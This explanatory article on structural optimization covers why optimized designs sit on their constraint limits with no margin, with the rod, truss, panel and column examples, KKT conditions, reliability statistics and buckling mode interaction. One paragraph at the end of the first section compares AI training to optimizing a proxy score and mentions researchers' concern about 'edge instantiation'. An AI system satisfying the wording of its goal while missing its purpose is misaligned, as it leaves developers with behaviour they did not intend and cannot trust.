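# Optimized engineering designs that sit on their constraint limits with no margin

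## What it means for a design to sit on its limits

Structural optimization uses calculation to find the best structure for a stated purpose, most often the lightest one that will still do its job. Engineers apply it to aircraft, spacecraft, car bodies and machine parts. Vanderplaats (2005), in *Structural Optimization for Statics, Dynamics and Beyond*, estimated that removing one pound from a spacecraft is worth about $20,000 per flight, and that removing about 200 pounds from a commercial aircraft adds a paying passenger for the life of the aircraft. However, the resulting designs tend to meet several of their requirements exactly, with no margin, and some fail when the loads, the material or the shape differ slightly from what the calculation assumed.

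### The parts of a design problem

Suppose an engineer wants the lightest steel bracket that will hold up one end of a bookshelf. The design variables are the quantities the engineer can change, here the thickness of the steel and the depth of the bracket at the wall. The objective is the quantity to minimize, here the weight. The constraints are the requirements the bracket must meet: the stress in the steel (force per unit of area) may not exceed a stated limit, the tip may not droop by more than two millimeters, and the steel may not be thinner than the thinnest sheet the workshop can buy. The engineer settles everything else beforehand by assuming that the bracket carries 20 kilograms of books, the steel has its catalogue strength and stiffness, and the finished part matches the drawing. These assumed loads, material properties and dimensions are the nominal conditions.

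Real problems have more constraints. *Structural Optimization* (Vanderplaats, 1982) lists limits on deflection, vibration frequency, stability and flutter among the common ones. Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration that airflow can cause in a wing. A structure usually has to satisfy these limits under several separate sets of loads. Most of the limits are one-sided. For example, the stress may not exceed the stated value, but it can be far below it.

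Suppose the computer returns a bracket whose tip droops by exactly two millimeters and whose highest stress is 60 percent of the limit. The droop constraint is active because the design meets it exactly. The stress constraint is not active, and the distance between the actual stress and the limit is the margin. If the owner buys a few more books and the load rises to 22 kilograms, the droop grows to 2.2 millimeters and exceeds its limit, while the stress rises only to 66 percent of its limit. The heavier load is an off-nominal condition, as a thinner sheet of steel or a crooked weld would be. Stroud, in *Optimization of Composite Structures*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, uses the term "off-design" for conditions that the original requirements left out. How much the lack of margin matters depends on what happens when the design exceeds the limit. The shelf's extra droop is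 a blemish at worst, but a column that exceeds its limit may collapse.

*Structural Design Applications of Mathematical Programming Techniques* (Pope and Schmit, 1971) uses a column of this kind as its introductory example. The task was to find the diameter and wall thickness of the lightest tube, 100 inches long, that could carry 5,000 pounds of compression along its axis. The tube had to carry the load without buckling (bowing suddenly sideways), without its thin wall crumpling, and without the stress exceeding 20,000 pounds per square inch. Its diameter could be at most 3.5 inches, and its wall had to be at least 0.04 inches thick. The lightest tube weighed 4.0 pounds. It was exactly at the bowing limit and the minimum wall thickness, but its stress was only about 12,400 pounds per square inch.

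Pope and Schmit then relaxed the two limits on dimensions, allowing a diameter of 5 inches and a wall of 0.015 inches. The best tube now weighed 2.52 pounds and reached the bowing, crumpling and stress limits together. They called the coincidence with the stress limit fortuitous. The original minimum thickness, though not a strength requirement, had given the tube its margin against both crumpling and overstress, and relaxing it removed that margin.

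### Sizing, shape and topology

Engineers give the optimizer much more freedom in some problems than in others. Saitou, Izui and colleagues (2005), in *A Survey of Structural Optimization in Mechanical Product Development*, distinguish three levels. Sizing optimization adjusts a fixed list of dimensions, such as the thickness of the bracket. Shape optimization also moves the boundary, so the bracket's lower edge may become a curve, but every part stays connected to the same neighbors. Topology optimization determines where material or bars exist, as well as how thick they are, so it can open holes in a solid plate. Anantasuresh (2025), in *Stiff and light statically determinate three-bar truss*, repeats a common view among engineers that optimizing shape and size cannot make up for the wrong topology.

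In topology optimization, the usual objective is stiffness and the usual constraint is a limit on material. An engineer might ask for the stiffest bracket that fills no more than 30 percent of a given block. The measure of stiffness is compliance, or how much a structure gives way under a load, so lower compliance means a stiffer structure. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) defines compliance as the total strain energy in the system, which is the energy the load stores in the structure by deforming it. Because compliance is a single total for the whole structure under the loads in the problem, it does not show the stress at any particular point or the response to a load from another direction.

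*Aims, scope, methods, history and unified terminology of computer-aided topology optimization* (Rozvany, 2001) gives the smallest example of the method. Four square blocks form a larger square. Two of them touch a wall, one of the others carries a load, and the designer may fill at most three. There are four ways to leave one block out. One cuts the load off from the wall, and of the three that work, one gives the least movement at the loaded corner. A person can check every case with four blocks, but with 40,000 the number of combinations has more than 12,000 digits, too many for any computer to try.

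Programs get around this by letting each block, or element, have any density between almost nothing and fully solid. Bendsøe (2003), in *Aspects of Topology Optimization and Bone-Remodelling Schemes*, compares the result to a picture made of gray dots. The program calculates how the structure deforms under the load, and then how much the compliance would change if each element became slightly denser. It removes material where it contributes little and adds material where it contributes most, keeping the total within the allowed amount, and then calculates again. After many rounds the structure stops changing.

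Without a correction, this procedure produces large gray areas of intermediate density, which no workshop can make out of ordinary solid metal. Bendsøe's remedy was to set the stiffness of an element equal to its density raised to a power greater than one. If the power is three, an element at half density uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. The optimizer therefore gets a stiffer design from the same material by using elements that are nearly solid or nearly empty, and a final step rounds each one to solid or void. A brace that would help only against a sideways push adds almost no stiffness under a downward load, so the procedure tends to remove it if the downward load is the only one in the problem.

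### From Michell's frames to constrained optimization

The search for the least material is much older than the computer. In 1904 the Australian engineer Michell, in *The Limits of Economy of Material in Frame-structures* (1904), asked how little material a frame of bars needs in order to carry given forces. He wrote the volume of the frame as

V = Σ (length × tension) / P + Σ (length × compression) / Q

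where the first sum runs over the bars in tension and the second over the bars in compression, and P and Q are the greatest stresses that the designer allows in each. Dividing the force in a bar by its allowable stress gives the thinnest bar that is still acceptable. The formula therefore places every bar exactly at its limit before the search for the best layout has begun. For a load at the middle of a span, Michell found that the ideal frame combines two quarter-circle arcs with straight spokes and tangents, and that keeping the whole frame on one side of the line between the supports costs 22 percent more material. His compressive limit Q is the same for a long bar as for a short one, so the tendency of slender bars to buckle does not enter the result.

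According to *Optimum Structures* (1965), a minimum-weight frame of this kind is also the stiffest structure of its weight for the system of forces it has to carry. This result links Michell's frames to the later practice of minimizing compliance, but it too covers only the forces in the problem.

Designers turned the idea of full use into two practical rules, both of which Stroud describes. According to the rule of fully stressed design, a structure is lightest when every member reaches its allowable stress under at least one set of loads. To apply it, the designer multiplies each member's thickness by the ratio of its stress to the allowable stress, so a member at half its limit becomes half as thick. Resizing changes how the forces are distributed, so the designer repeats the calculation and resizing until the values converge.

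According to the rule of simultaneous failure, a structure is lightest when two or more kinds of failure would occur at the same load. Stroud's example is a metal panel with upright ribs and four dimensions to choose. The designer fixed two proportions from experience and solved two equations for the rest, so that the whole panel and one small part of it would each buckle at the load the panel had to carry.

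These rules made it an explicit goal of design to leave no margin. If a member was stronger than it needed to be, the designer was supposed to remove the excess material. Vanderplaats finds the same ambition in "The Deacon's Masterpiece," a comic poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes about a carriage with no part weaker than the rest. The carriage lasts a hundred years to the day and then falls apart all at once.

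A member at its allowable stress is not about to break if that stress is well below the strength of the material, so designers who followed the rules were not necessarily reckless. Pope and Schmit explain that civil engineers commonly obtained the allowable stress by applying a safety factor, the ratio of required strength to expected load. This built a reserve into the limit, and optimization then removed any additional margin between the design and the limit.

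In a 1960 paper, Lucien Schmit, an engineer at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, showed that a fully stressed structure is not necessarily the lightest. Friedmann (2021), in *Lucien A. Schmit Jr*, a memorial for the US National Academy of Engineering, treats the paper as the beginning of modern structural synthesis. Schmit's example was a truss of three bars meeting at a joint, which had to withstand a 20,000-pound load that slanted sometimes one way and sometimes the other. Fully stressed design removes the middle bar and gives a truss of 2.83 pounds. The lightest truss keeps the middle bar and weighs 2.64 pounds, about 7 percent less. In this lighter truss, one outer bar reaches its limit of 20,000 pounds per square inch under each load, while the stress in the middle bar never exceeds about 14,600.

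Schmit instead wrote every requirement as a limit that the design may not cross and let the calculation find which limits become active. Pope and Schmit observe that earlier authors had picked the critical constraints in advance, and a wrong pick could produce a design that broke a requirement nobody had checked. After 1960 an engineer no longer had to ask for zero margin. Designs usually reached some of their limits anyway, because the only objective was to minimize weight and extra strength nearly always adds weight.

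Topology optimization in its present form followed in the late 1980s. Earlier methods that moved the boundary of a part kept the designer's initial topology and needed a new computational mesh as the shape changed. Bendsøe and Kikuchi removed both restrictions in *Generating optimal topologies in structural design using a homogenization method* (1988), and Bendsøe proposed the simpler density method a year later. Friedmann writes that commercial programs can now handle hundreds of thousands of design variables. Vanderplaats recalls a practical limit of perhaps 50 at the end of the 1960s.

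### No margin, a missing requirement or a faulty model

An optimized structure can pass every check and still perform poorly in use. One cause is a lack of margin on a stated limit, as with the bracket that droops too far under 22 kilograms. The engineer listed the right requirement and calculated correctly, but the load was larger than the nominal one. A stricter droop limit would have prevented the problem, but it would also have made the bracket heavier.

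A design may also lack a property that the designer needs but did not write into the problem. Pope and Schmit point out that their tube is loaded only along its axis, and that the problem ignores any sideways load that might act at the same time. Vanderplaats shows that when the engineer leaves manufacturing out of a topology optimization problem, the results are often attractive structures that a factory cannot easily make. Requiring a little more stiffness would not make such a part easier to cast. The engineer has to add the missing requirement, as Vanderplaats did for another support by adding constraints so that a foundry could cast it.

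Finally, a design may satisfy a constraint only because the model used to check it contains an error. Rozvany gives the example of a sharp inward corner, where the stress is infinite in theory. A computer model calculates stress only at certain points, or as an average over each element, so it gives a finite value. A design with such a corner can satisfy the stress constraint in the model, perhaps even with apparent margin, and still crack in use. Rozvany proposes a second round of shape optimization to deal with the corner.

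A panel that Stroud analyzed is harder to categorize than these simple examples. It was made of graphite fibers in epoxy, and a computer minimized its weight for a given compressive load at one low temperature. When Stroud recalculated the panel at a temperature only 18 kelvins higher, the buckling load fell to 20 percent of the design load. The optimizer had set the fibers in the skin at an angle for which the skin carried almost none of the load at the design temperature, so the skin could be a tenth of a millimeter thick. Slight warming put the skin into compression, and it buckled. In a similar panel with the fibers fixed at 45 degrees, temperature made little difference. Stroud cautions that a panel may still carry much higher loads after its skin buckles, so this panel had not necessarily lost four-fifths of its strength.

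The panel had no margin against buckling, and nobody had specified that it must also work at a higher temperature. If the loss from warming stayed in proportion, covering it would require about a fivefold margin. Stroud recommends including the other conditions in the design problem from the start, which addresses a missing requirement more than a thin margin. The model could predict the drop once someone ran it at a second temperature.

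It is therefore an open question whether the lack of margin, the missing requirement and the faulty model are one problem or three. The question matters for AI because training an AI system is also optimization against a written measure. Developers adjust a very large number of internal values to improve a score that only approximates what they want. Some researchers expect strong optimizers to settle on extreme solutions that fit the wording of a goal but miss its purpose, which they call edge instantiation. A reserve like those engineers build into bridges and aircraft might protect against all three engineering failures if they have a single cause. If the causes are separate, a reserve will help where the margin is thin, but an incomplete specification or a flawed score will need some other remedy.

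## Why optimization drives designs to their limits, and when it does not

A steel rod that holds up a hanging weight is among the simplest design problems in engineering, and it already shows how optimization removes margin. Suppose the rod must carry 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten metric tons, and its steel yields (begins to stretch permanently) at a stress of 250 megapascals. One megapascal, or MPa, is one newton per square millimeter. For a rod with cross-sectional area A, the constraint is

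100,000 / A ≤ 250

and the area must be at least 400 square millimeters. For a given length, the rod's weight is proportional to its area. Any thicker rod is heavier than it needs to be, and any thinner rod violates the constraint. The optimum is therefore exactly 400 square millimeters, and the stress in it is exactly 250 MPa.

Other numbers would lead to the same outcome. Weight falls steadily as the rod gets thinner, so only a constraint can end the search, and the resulting design has no margin against that constraint. Without the stress limit, the optimal thickness would be zero. Engineers use this reasoning, called monotonicity analysis, to work out which constraints may be active before they run a full optimization. *Activity Analysis* (Williams, 1994) developed a related method. In one design example, it narrowed the search to a region with only one quantity left to vary and a single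 point where three inequality constraints met. Searching the one that contained the optimum took 8.1 seconds, compared with 46.3 seconds for the original problem.

### The conditions at an optimum

Most problems have too many variables and constraints for anyone to see the answer by inspection. The general rules for recognizing an optimum are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, named after three mathematicians. Write the problem as minimizing an objective f(x) while keeping every constraint function gᵢ(x) at or below zero. For the rod, g is the stress minus 250 MPa, so it is negative when the rod has margin and zero when the constraint is active. If the functions are smooth, then apart from some degenerate cases the best design satisfies

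∇f + Σ λᵢ ∇gᵢ = 0

gᵢ ≤ 0, λᵢ ≥ 0

λᵢ gᵢ = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes of a function with respect to each design variable, and each constraint has its own multiplier, λᵢ. In the top line, the slopes of the objective and those of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, cancel out, so any small change that would improve the objective would also violate an active constraint. The bottom line, called complementary slackness, sets the product of each constraint's margin and multiplier to zero, so at least one of them must be zero. A constraint with margin therefore drops out of the top line, and deleting it would not let a small change improve the design.

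For the rod, the top line becomes 1 − λ × 100,000 / A² = 0. The multiplier cannot be zero, because that would give 1 = 0, so the margin must be zero by complementary slackness. The area is then 400 square millimeters, and the multiplier is 400² / 100,000, or 1.6 square millimeters per MPa.

Keeping the stress a small amount d below its limit worsens the objective by about λ times d, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. Keeping the rod 10 MPa below yield should take an extra 16 square millimeters of steel, and the exact figure is 16.7. The estimate is less accurate for larger margins. For 50 MPa, the estimate is 80 square millimeters and the exact figure is 100. An engineer with many active constraints can still use the multipliers to find where a little margin would worsen the objective only slightly.

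Oregon State University's *Constrained Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, a course page on engineering design, has an example with two variables. The task is to minimize

2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² − 10x₁ − 10x₂

while x₁² + x₂² stays at or below 5 and 3x₁ + x₂ stays at or below 6. The solver does not know in advance which constraints are active, so it guesses and checks. If neither is active, the minimum lies at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, where the sum of squares is 25, five times the limit. If only the sum of squares is active, the conditions give x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a multiplier of 1. The other constraint then has a value of 5 against its limit of 6, so the guess was right. Tightening the limit on the sum of squares from 5 to 4.9 would raise the minimum by about 0.1. Tightening the other limit from 6 to 5.5 would change nothing, because the design already has that margin for free.

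This optimum has one active constraint and two variables, so the design can still move along the constraint boundary, and the objective determines the best point on it. When there are as many active constraints as variables, the constraints alone determine the design. Papalambros (1993), in *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal Design*, calls such a design constraint-bound and writes that early, preliminary models often have solutions of this kind. These solutions offer little insight into trade-offs, so Papalambros recommends finding them early, partly so that the engineer can revise the model.

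### What scatter does to a design with no margin

Suppose a workshop makes many rods with a cross-section of exactly 400 square millimeters. Their loads scatter symmetrically around 100 kilonewtons, their yield strengths scatter symmetrically around 250 MPa, and the two are independent. The difference between strength and stress is then symmetric around zero, so about half the rods yield.

Better quality control does not change that fraction, but it does reduce the excess stress. Half the rods yield whether the standard deviations of load and strength are 10 percent and 5 percent or 1 percent and 0.5 percent. With bell-shaped (normal) scatter, the stress in the rods that yield exceeds their strength by an average of about 22 MPa in the first case and about 2 MPa in the second.

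Engineers usually express the same result through the reliability index, β, which is the number of standard deviations between the average design condition and failure. *Homotopy methods for constraint relaxation in unilevel reliability based design optimization*, by Agarwal, Gano and colleagues, gives the standard estimate of the failure probability as Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A design whose average condition is exactly on the limit has an index of zero, so its estimated failure probability is one half. A safety factor or a reliability target makes the rod thicker, which raises the index.

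With several active constraints, the chance of violating at least one of them is higher. If there are n and their errors are independent, the design satisfies all of them with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so it violates at least one with probability

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

This is 75 percent for two active constraints, 97 percent for five and 99.9 percent for ten.

Real errors are rarely independent, since one heavy load can raise both stress and deflection. *Reliability-Based Optimization for Multiple Constraints with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Daum, Deb and Branke, 2009) gives bounds that hold for any correlation. The probability of violating at least one constraint lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of the individual probabilities. If several constraints each have a 50 percent chance of being violated, the chance of violating at least one is therefore between 50 and 100 percent.

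Daum and colleagues describe the correlation between two constraints as an angle. They rescale the uncertain quantities so that errors are equally likely in every direction, find the direction of the nearest failure for each constraint, and measure the angle between the two directions. At zero degrees, the same errors violate both constraints, so one of them is redundant. At 90 degrees, the constraints are independent. Near 180 degrees, almost any error that relieves one constraint violates the other.

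For a design exactly on two straight-line limits, the safe errors form a wedge. If the angle between the failure directions is θ, the wedge covers 180 − θ of the 360 degrees, and the probability of violating at least one constraint is 1/2 + θ/360. Daum and colleagues studied the design of a car for side impacts, in which one pair of constraints was only 10 degrees apart. Another pair, limits on pelvic force and chest injury, was 148 degrees apart. With no margin against either constraint in a pair, the probability would be about 53 percent for the first pair and 91 percent for the second. The number of active constraints alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

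### Objectives that contain their own trade-off

Some objectives have a minimum without any help from a constraint. Suppose an engineer is choosing the thickness t, in centimeters, of the insulation on a hot tank. The insulation costs 4t dollars a year and the escaping heat costs 100/t dollars a year, so the total is

4t + 100/t

The slope, 4 − 100/t², is zero at t = 5, where the total is 40 dollars. If there is room for 12 centimeters, the space constraint has 7 centimeters of margin and a multiplier of zero. The optimum is called interior because it lies between the edges of the permitted range.

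Small errors do much less harm here than in the rod. If the installer makes the insulation 10 percent too thin, the yearly cost rises from 40 dollars to 40.22, about half a percent, because the slope of the cost curve is zero at the optimum. A rod 10 percent too thin has a stress of about 278 MPa under the nominal load, which violates its constraint. Whether the optimum is interior also depends on the constraints. If there were room for only 4 centimeters of insulation, the space constraint would be active and the yearly cost would be 41 dollars.

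Some engineers expect good designs to look more like the insulation than the rod. *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design* is a half-humorous list of rules for a university design class. In the eighth law, Akin writes that in nature the optimum is almost always somewhere in the middle, and adds, "Distrust assertions that the optimum is at an extreme point." Akin says the laws came partly from other people's experience but mostly from personal mistakes, so they are practical advice rather than study results.

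In *Natural optima occur in the middle* (2015), the mathematician John D. Cook points out that linear programming contradicts the law in his title. A linear program's objective and constraints are all straight-line functions, and its optimum is always at a corner of the permitted region. Cook reconciles the two by noting that nature is often close to linear in the middle of a range but less so at the extremes, where curvature can move the optimum away from the edge. An optimum at an extreme may therefore be a sign that part of the model is unrealistic.

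The rod fits this reading well because its model includes neither the cost of yielding nor the possibility of a heavier load. If the engineer added the expected cost of failures to the cost of the steel, the objective would contain a trade-off like the one in the insulation problem, and the best area would be larger than 400 square millimeters when failures are expensive. Papalambros gives similar advice about constraint-bound designs, with a more precise test for when to be suspicious.

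A reader of Cook's article objected that Akin's eighth law may reflect selection bias. The reader argued that people tend to think of something as an optimization problem when the answer is not obvious, which favors problems whose optimum could plausibly be in the interior, and that problems with an obvious optimum at the boundary are too boring to remember. The reader also noted that Akin's thirteenth law appears to contradict the eighth, since it says nothing justifies making a design better than its requirements dictate.

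The two laws are easier to reconcile if "extreme" refers to the design variables. A 400-square-millimeter rod has no margin on stress, but it is a medium size among the rods a workshop could make. Minimizing weight, as the thirteenth law recommends, normally leaves zero margin on a requirement. An optimized part that is as thin or as long as the problem allows is more suspicious, because the engineer may have chosen those bounds for convenience.

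### How often real problems have active constraints

Papers on reliability-based design often begin by saying that optimization leaves little margin. Du and Huang, in *Reliability-Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints*, write that it "usually" pushes designs to the limits of their constraints, and Daum and colleagues say that in most problems the optimum lies where several constraint boundaries meet. Both claims appear in the introductions of papers that offer a remedy, and neither comes with a count of how often this happens.

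Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, studied Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which design to test next when each test is slow or expensive. They focused on cases where nobody knows the limits in advance and an unacceptable design fails during the test. Their example is an airplane wing from which an engineer removes material until it starts to break, so the best wing is the last one before failure. To check whether this is typical, they examined nine standard mechanical design problems, including a truss, a spring, a pressure vessel and a gear train. Where the best design was not already known, they approximated it with a search of millions of evaluations. All nine optima had at least one active constraint, meaning a limit that the design had reached.

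However, Tian and colleagues list only 14 of the 66 constraints in those problems as active. The problems had 73 design variables between them, so the 14 listed constraints cannot have determined most of them. Either trade-offs within the objective determined the rest, or those variables reached the ends of their permitted ranges, which the constraint count leaves out.

Omitting the variable bounds can matter a great deal, as the car side-impact problem shows. Shan and Wang (2009), in *Reliable Space Pursuing for Reliability-based Design Optimization with Black-box Performance Functions*, minimized the weight of the car while requiring it to satisfy each of ten crash constraints with a probability of at least 99.87 percent. The best design met two of the ten requirements with essentially nothing to spare, and five of its seven design variables were at the ends of their ranges. Together, the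 active requirements and bounds equal the number of variables, so the design is constraint-bound even though only a fifth of the crash constraints are active. The example also shows that requiring a margin moves the limit, but the optimizer still reaches it, leaving exactly the margin that the engineer required.

The proportions are lower in counts from electric power grids, where the task is to run the generators at the lowest cost without overloading the network. *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) reports averages over many versions of two standard grids.

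| Problem | Inequality constraints | Active at the optimum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mechanical designs, combined | 66 | 14 | Tian and colleagues |
| Car side impact | 10 | 2 | Shan and Wang |
| Cantilever beam | 2 | 1 | Shan and Wang |
| Power grid with 57 nodes | 142 | 6.0 on average | *Diffusion-based learning framework* |
| Power grid with 118 nodes | 452 | 22.7 on average | *Diffusion-based learning framework* |

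The number of active constraints depends on the shape of the objective. The same paper includes artificial problems with 250 constraints and 50 quantities free to vary. One quadratic problem averaged about 30 active constraints. Another, with a concave objective, averaged about 52, roughly one for every free quantity. A concave objective curves downward, so it has no minimum in the interior.

The evidence suggests that when the objective is weight or cost, the optimum nearly always has some active constraints, but usually only a minority of the constraints are active. Selection bias probably affects these samples too, in the opposite direction from the bias Cook's reader described, because researchers who test methods for constrained problems have little reason to include problems in which the constraints make no difference. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some problems have interior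 optima, particularly when the constraints are set by a user rather than by a physical limit.

### Whether an active constraint is dangerous

The half of the rods that violate the constraint do not necessarily fail. Agarwal and colleagues warn that deterministic optima might lead to catastrophic failure, but as with the bookshelf bracket, whether this happens depends in part on what happens beyond the limit. Common structural steel that yields at 250 MPa does not break until the stress reaches about 400 MPa. A rod stressed to 275 MPa becomes permanently longer, which may ruin a precise machine, but it still holds the weight. Agarwal and colleagues allow for such differences by separating hard constraints, which represent critical ways for the design to fail, from soft ones, which represent considerations such as cost and marketing. They expect a high failure probability especially when the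 hard constraints are active.

A high probability of violating a constraint does not always matter. In an example from Du and Huang, a designer wants a container to hold exactly one cubic meter. *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter, counts an equality requirement like this one as active in every acceptable design. Because the dimensions vary slightly in manufacturing, the probability that a finished container holds exactly one cubic meter is zero. The designer may still be perfectly satisfied with every container, since the requirement expressed a preference and a small deviation does no harm.

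The danger also depends on whether the written limit already contains a margin. Tian and colleagues examined nine problems, including a welded beam with a maximum shear stress of 13,000 pounds per square inch and a pressure vessel with a maximum length of 240 inches. They describe the active constraints as physical limits on performance, but exceeding the length limit by an inch would not in itself make the vessel burst. The beam's stress limit may likewise include a margin, as civil engineers' allowable stresses did.

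Even the one-half result for the rod assumes that 250 MPa is the steel's average strength, but steel standards usually state a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the average bar yields at 275 MPa, with a standard deviation of 15 MPa. A rod of 400 square millimeters under exactly 100 kilonewtons would then yield about 5 percent of the time, even though the constraint is still active. To judge how risky an optimum is, an engineer therefore has to know where the limits came from as well as which ones are active. This matters most for designs that can collapse suddenly, such as a slender column or a thin shell, because they may have no reserve beyond the limit, whereas the rod has one between yielding and breaking.

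## Buckling theory and tests of structures whose failure modes coincide

Slender columns and thin shells can buckle and collapse suddenly, often while the stress is far below the material's strength. Optimization tends to make several kinds of buckling occur at the same load. In some structures, this makes failure more sudden and means that small errors in shape can greatly reduce the load the structure can carry.

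### How structures buckle

An upright plastic ruler stays straight under a light push from above. At a certain load, the buckling load, it bows sideways, and very little extra force then bows it much further. The ruler springs back when the push stops, so the plastic has not failed. Bending the ruler has become easier than compressing it further. Bushnell, in *Shell Buckling*, explains the sudden collapse of thin curved walls in a similar way. A thin wall is far stiffer against compression in its own plane than against bending, so it can store a lot of energy while hardly changing shape. It has to bend a great deal to release that energy.

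A buckling mode is a shape into which a structure can buckle, and each mode has its own buckling load. A column with hinged ends can bow in a single curve, or in an S at four times the load. An aircraft panel, a thin skin with ribs called stiffeners, has overall modes, in which the whole panel bows, and local modes, in which the skin ripples between the stiffeners or the stiffeners twist.

Structures also differ in their post-buckling behavior, meaning how much load they can carry after they buckle. A flat plate with supported edges is stable. It can carry more load after it buckles because rippling stretches it, and the stretching resists further movement. A slender column is nearly neutral, meaning that the load it can carry stays about the same as it bows. A thin cylinder compressed along its axis is unstable. Once it buckles, it can carry only a fraction of the load that buckled it, so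 it collapses if that load is a weight resting on top.

### What a small imperfection costs

Real structures never have exactly their intended shape. In his 1945 doctoral thesis, the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much such imperfections reduce a structure's strength. The simplest version of his theory uses four quantities: the load s, expressed as a fraction of the perfect structure's buckling load; the size e of the initial imperfection; the additional deflection x under load; and a number b that describes how quickly the structure weakens as it deflects.

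The structure's stiffness resists the deflection with a force proportional to x. The load pushes outward in proportion to the total deflection, s(x + e), and the weakening takes away a further bx³. In equilibrium these forces balance, so x − s(x + e) − bx³ = 0, or

(1 − s)x − bx³ = se

A perfect structure has e = 0 and can either stay straight, with x = 0, or follow the buckled path s = 1 − bx², on which the load falls as the deflection grows. If e is greater than zero, the structure deflects as soon as it carries any load and collapses before s reaches 1.

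To find the collapse load, hold s fixed and look at the left-hand side of the equation. As x grows, the left-hand side rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at x = √((1 − s)/3b), and its height is

2(1 − s)^(3/2) / (3√3 √b)

If the peak is higher than se, the structure can find a deflection at which the forces balance. If it is lower, no such deflection exists. At the greatest load the structure can carry, the two are therefore equal:

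(1 − s)^(3/2) = (3√3/2) √b se

With b = 1, imperfections of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 reduce the greatest load by about 2, 8 and 32 percent respectively. For small imperfections, the loss is proportional to the imperfection e raised to the power 2/3, so halving the imperfection removes only about 37 percent of the loss. Imperfection sensitivity is therefore hard to eliminate through better workmanship alone.

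The number b matters as much as the imperfection. With an imperfection of 0.01, raising b from 1 to 100 changes the reduction in maximum load from 8 percent to 32 percent. If b is zero, the equation gives x = se/(1 − s). The deflection then equals the original imperfection at half the buckling load and is nine times the imperfection at 90 percent of the buckling load, but the load does not peak below the buckling load. If b is negative, the structure becomes stiffer as it deflects and can carry more than its buckling load, as a plate does.

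### Why optimization makes buckling loads coincide

A structure first buckles in the mode with the lowest buckling load. To raise that load without adding weight, a designer has to move material from elsewhere in the structure, which usually lowers the buckling load of another mode. This makes the structure stronger until the two loads are equal. Moving more material after that makes it weaker, because the other mode then has the lowest load. A limit on dimensions may stop the process earlier, as the minimum wall thickness did in Pope and Schmit's tube.

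The search for the strongest column shows how easily a designer can miss this. The problem, which goes back to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to distribute a fixed volume of material along a column of fixed length so that it buckles at the highest possible load. *On the Optimal Design of Columns Against Buckling* (Cox and Overton, 1992) describes how researchers first got the answer wrong for a column clamped at both ends. In the paper's units, a column of uniform thickness clamped this way buckles at a load of about 39.5.

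In 1962 Tadjbakhsh and Keller assumed that the best column would buckle in only one mode, much as the uniform column does. In that mode, the column does not bend at two points, each a quarter of the way from an end. They therefore thinned the column around those points, down to zero thickness at the points themselves, and calculated a buckling load of about 52.6. In 1977 Olhoff and Rasmussen reported that this column's buckling load was only 30.5, about 23 percent less than that of the uniform column. The earlier calculation had left out a mode that bends the column where the material was missing.

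Olhoff and Rasmussen then searched again while allowing two modes to share the lowest load. Their column has some thickness everywhere and buckles in two different modes at a load of about 52.4, a third higher than the uniform column's. Later calculations by other researchers agreed with this load to within 0.001. The two buckling loads coincide as a result of the optimization, without the designer requiring it. However, these loads are for a perfect column, so they do not show how much an imperfection would lower the buckling load.

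Structures with many parts can have many coinciding modes. Peek and Triantafyllidis write in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* that engineers often optimize trusses so that several bars reach their buckling loads together. In their examples, every bar in compression does so, but the most damaging imperfection usually makes only a few of them buckle.

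### How two harmless modes become dangerous together

A model named after the Italian engineer Giuliano Augusti shows the effect with a rigid bar that stands upright on a pivot and carries a weight. One spring resists tilting north or south, and another resists tilting east or west. If one spring is much stiffer than the other, the bar leans in the weaker direction and can carry slightly more load as it does so. If the springs are equally stiff, the bar can also lean diagonally, and the load it can carry then falls. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, name this model and stiffened plates as the classical examples of such behavior.

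In a stiffened panel, bowing of the whole panel and rippling of the skin make each other worse. When the panel bows toward one side, it compresses the skin more, so the ripples grow. Rippled skin is less stiff, so the panel bows further. *Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004) uses the term "mode interaction" for this kind of strength loss when the design process has made the buckling loads equal or nearly equal.

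Byskov gives general equations for any number of modes. A reduced version with two modes is enough to show why the spacing of the buckling loads matters. Let x be the overall bowing, y the size of the ripples, and G and L the overall and local buckling loads of the perfect panel. With a suitable choice of units, the forces balance when

(1 − s/G)x − y² = (s/G)e

(1 − s/L)y − 2xy + ky³ = 0

Here s is the load in the same units as G and L, and e is an initial bow in the panel. The term y² represents the bowing that the ripples cause, and 2xy the growth of the ripples as the panel bows. The number k measures how much the skin stiffens after it ripples. Neither mode is unstable by itself. A panel held flat has x = 0, and its rippled skin can carry more than L. A panel kept from rippling has y = 0 and behaves like a neutral column.

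Now let both occur in a perfect panel whose local buckling load is 1 and whose overall buckling load G is higher. The overall equation gives x = y²/(1 − s/G). Substituting this into the local equation shows that, just after the skin ripples, the panel behaves like Koiter's structure with

b = 2/(1 − 1/G) − k

Suppose k is 6. If the overall buckling load is twice the local one (G = 2), b is −2, and the panel can carry more load after its skin ripples. If G is 1.5, b is zero. If G is 1.1, b is 16, and the load the panel carries falls as soon as the skin ripples. The same skin and stiffening effect can therefore give a stable or an unstable panel, depending on how close the two buckling loads are.

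The formula gives an infinite b when the loads coincide. Peek and Triantafyllidis found the same in their trusses as the buckling load of individual bars approached that of the whole truss. They warn against taking this literally: the result applies to infinitesimally small imperfections, and the range in which it is valid shrinks to nothing as the loads approach each other. For coinciding loads, the two equations have to be solved together. If L and G are both 1, the panel bows by x = se/(1 − s) until the skin ripples at 2x = 1 − s, so the greatest load satisfies

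(1 − s)² = 2se

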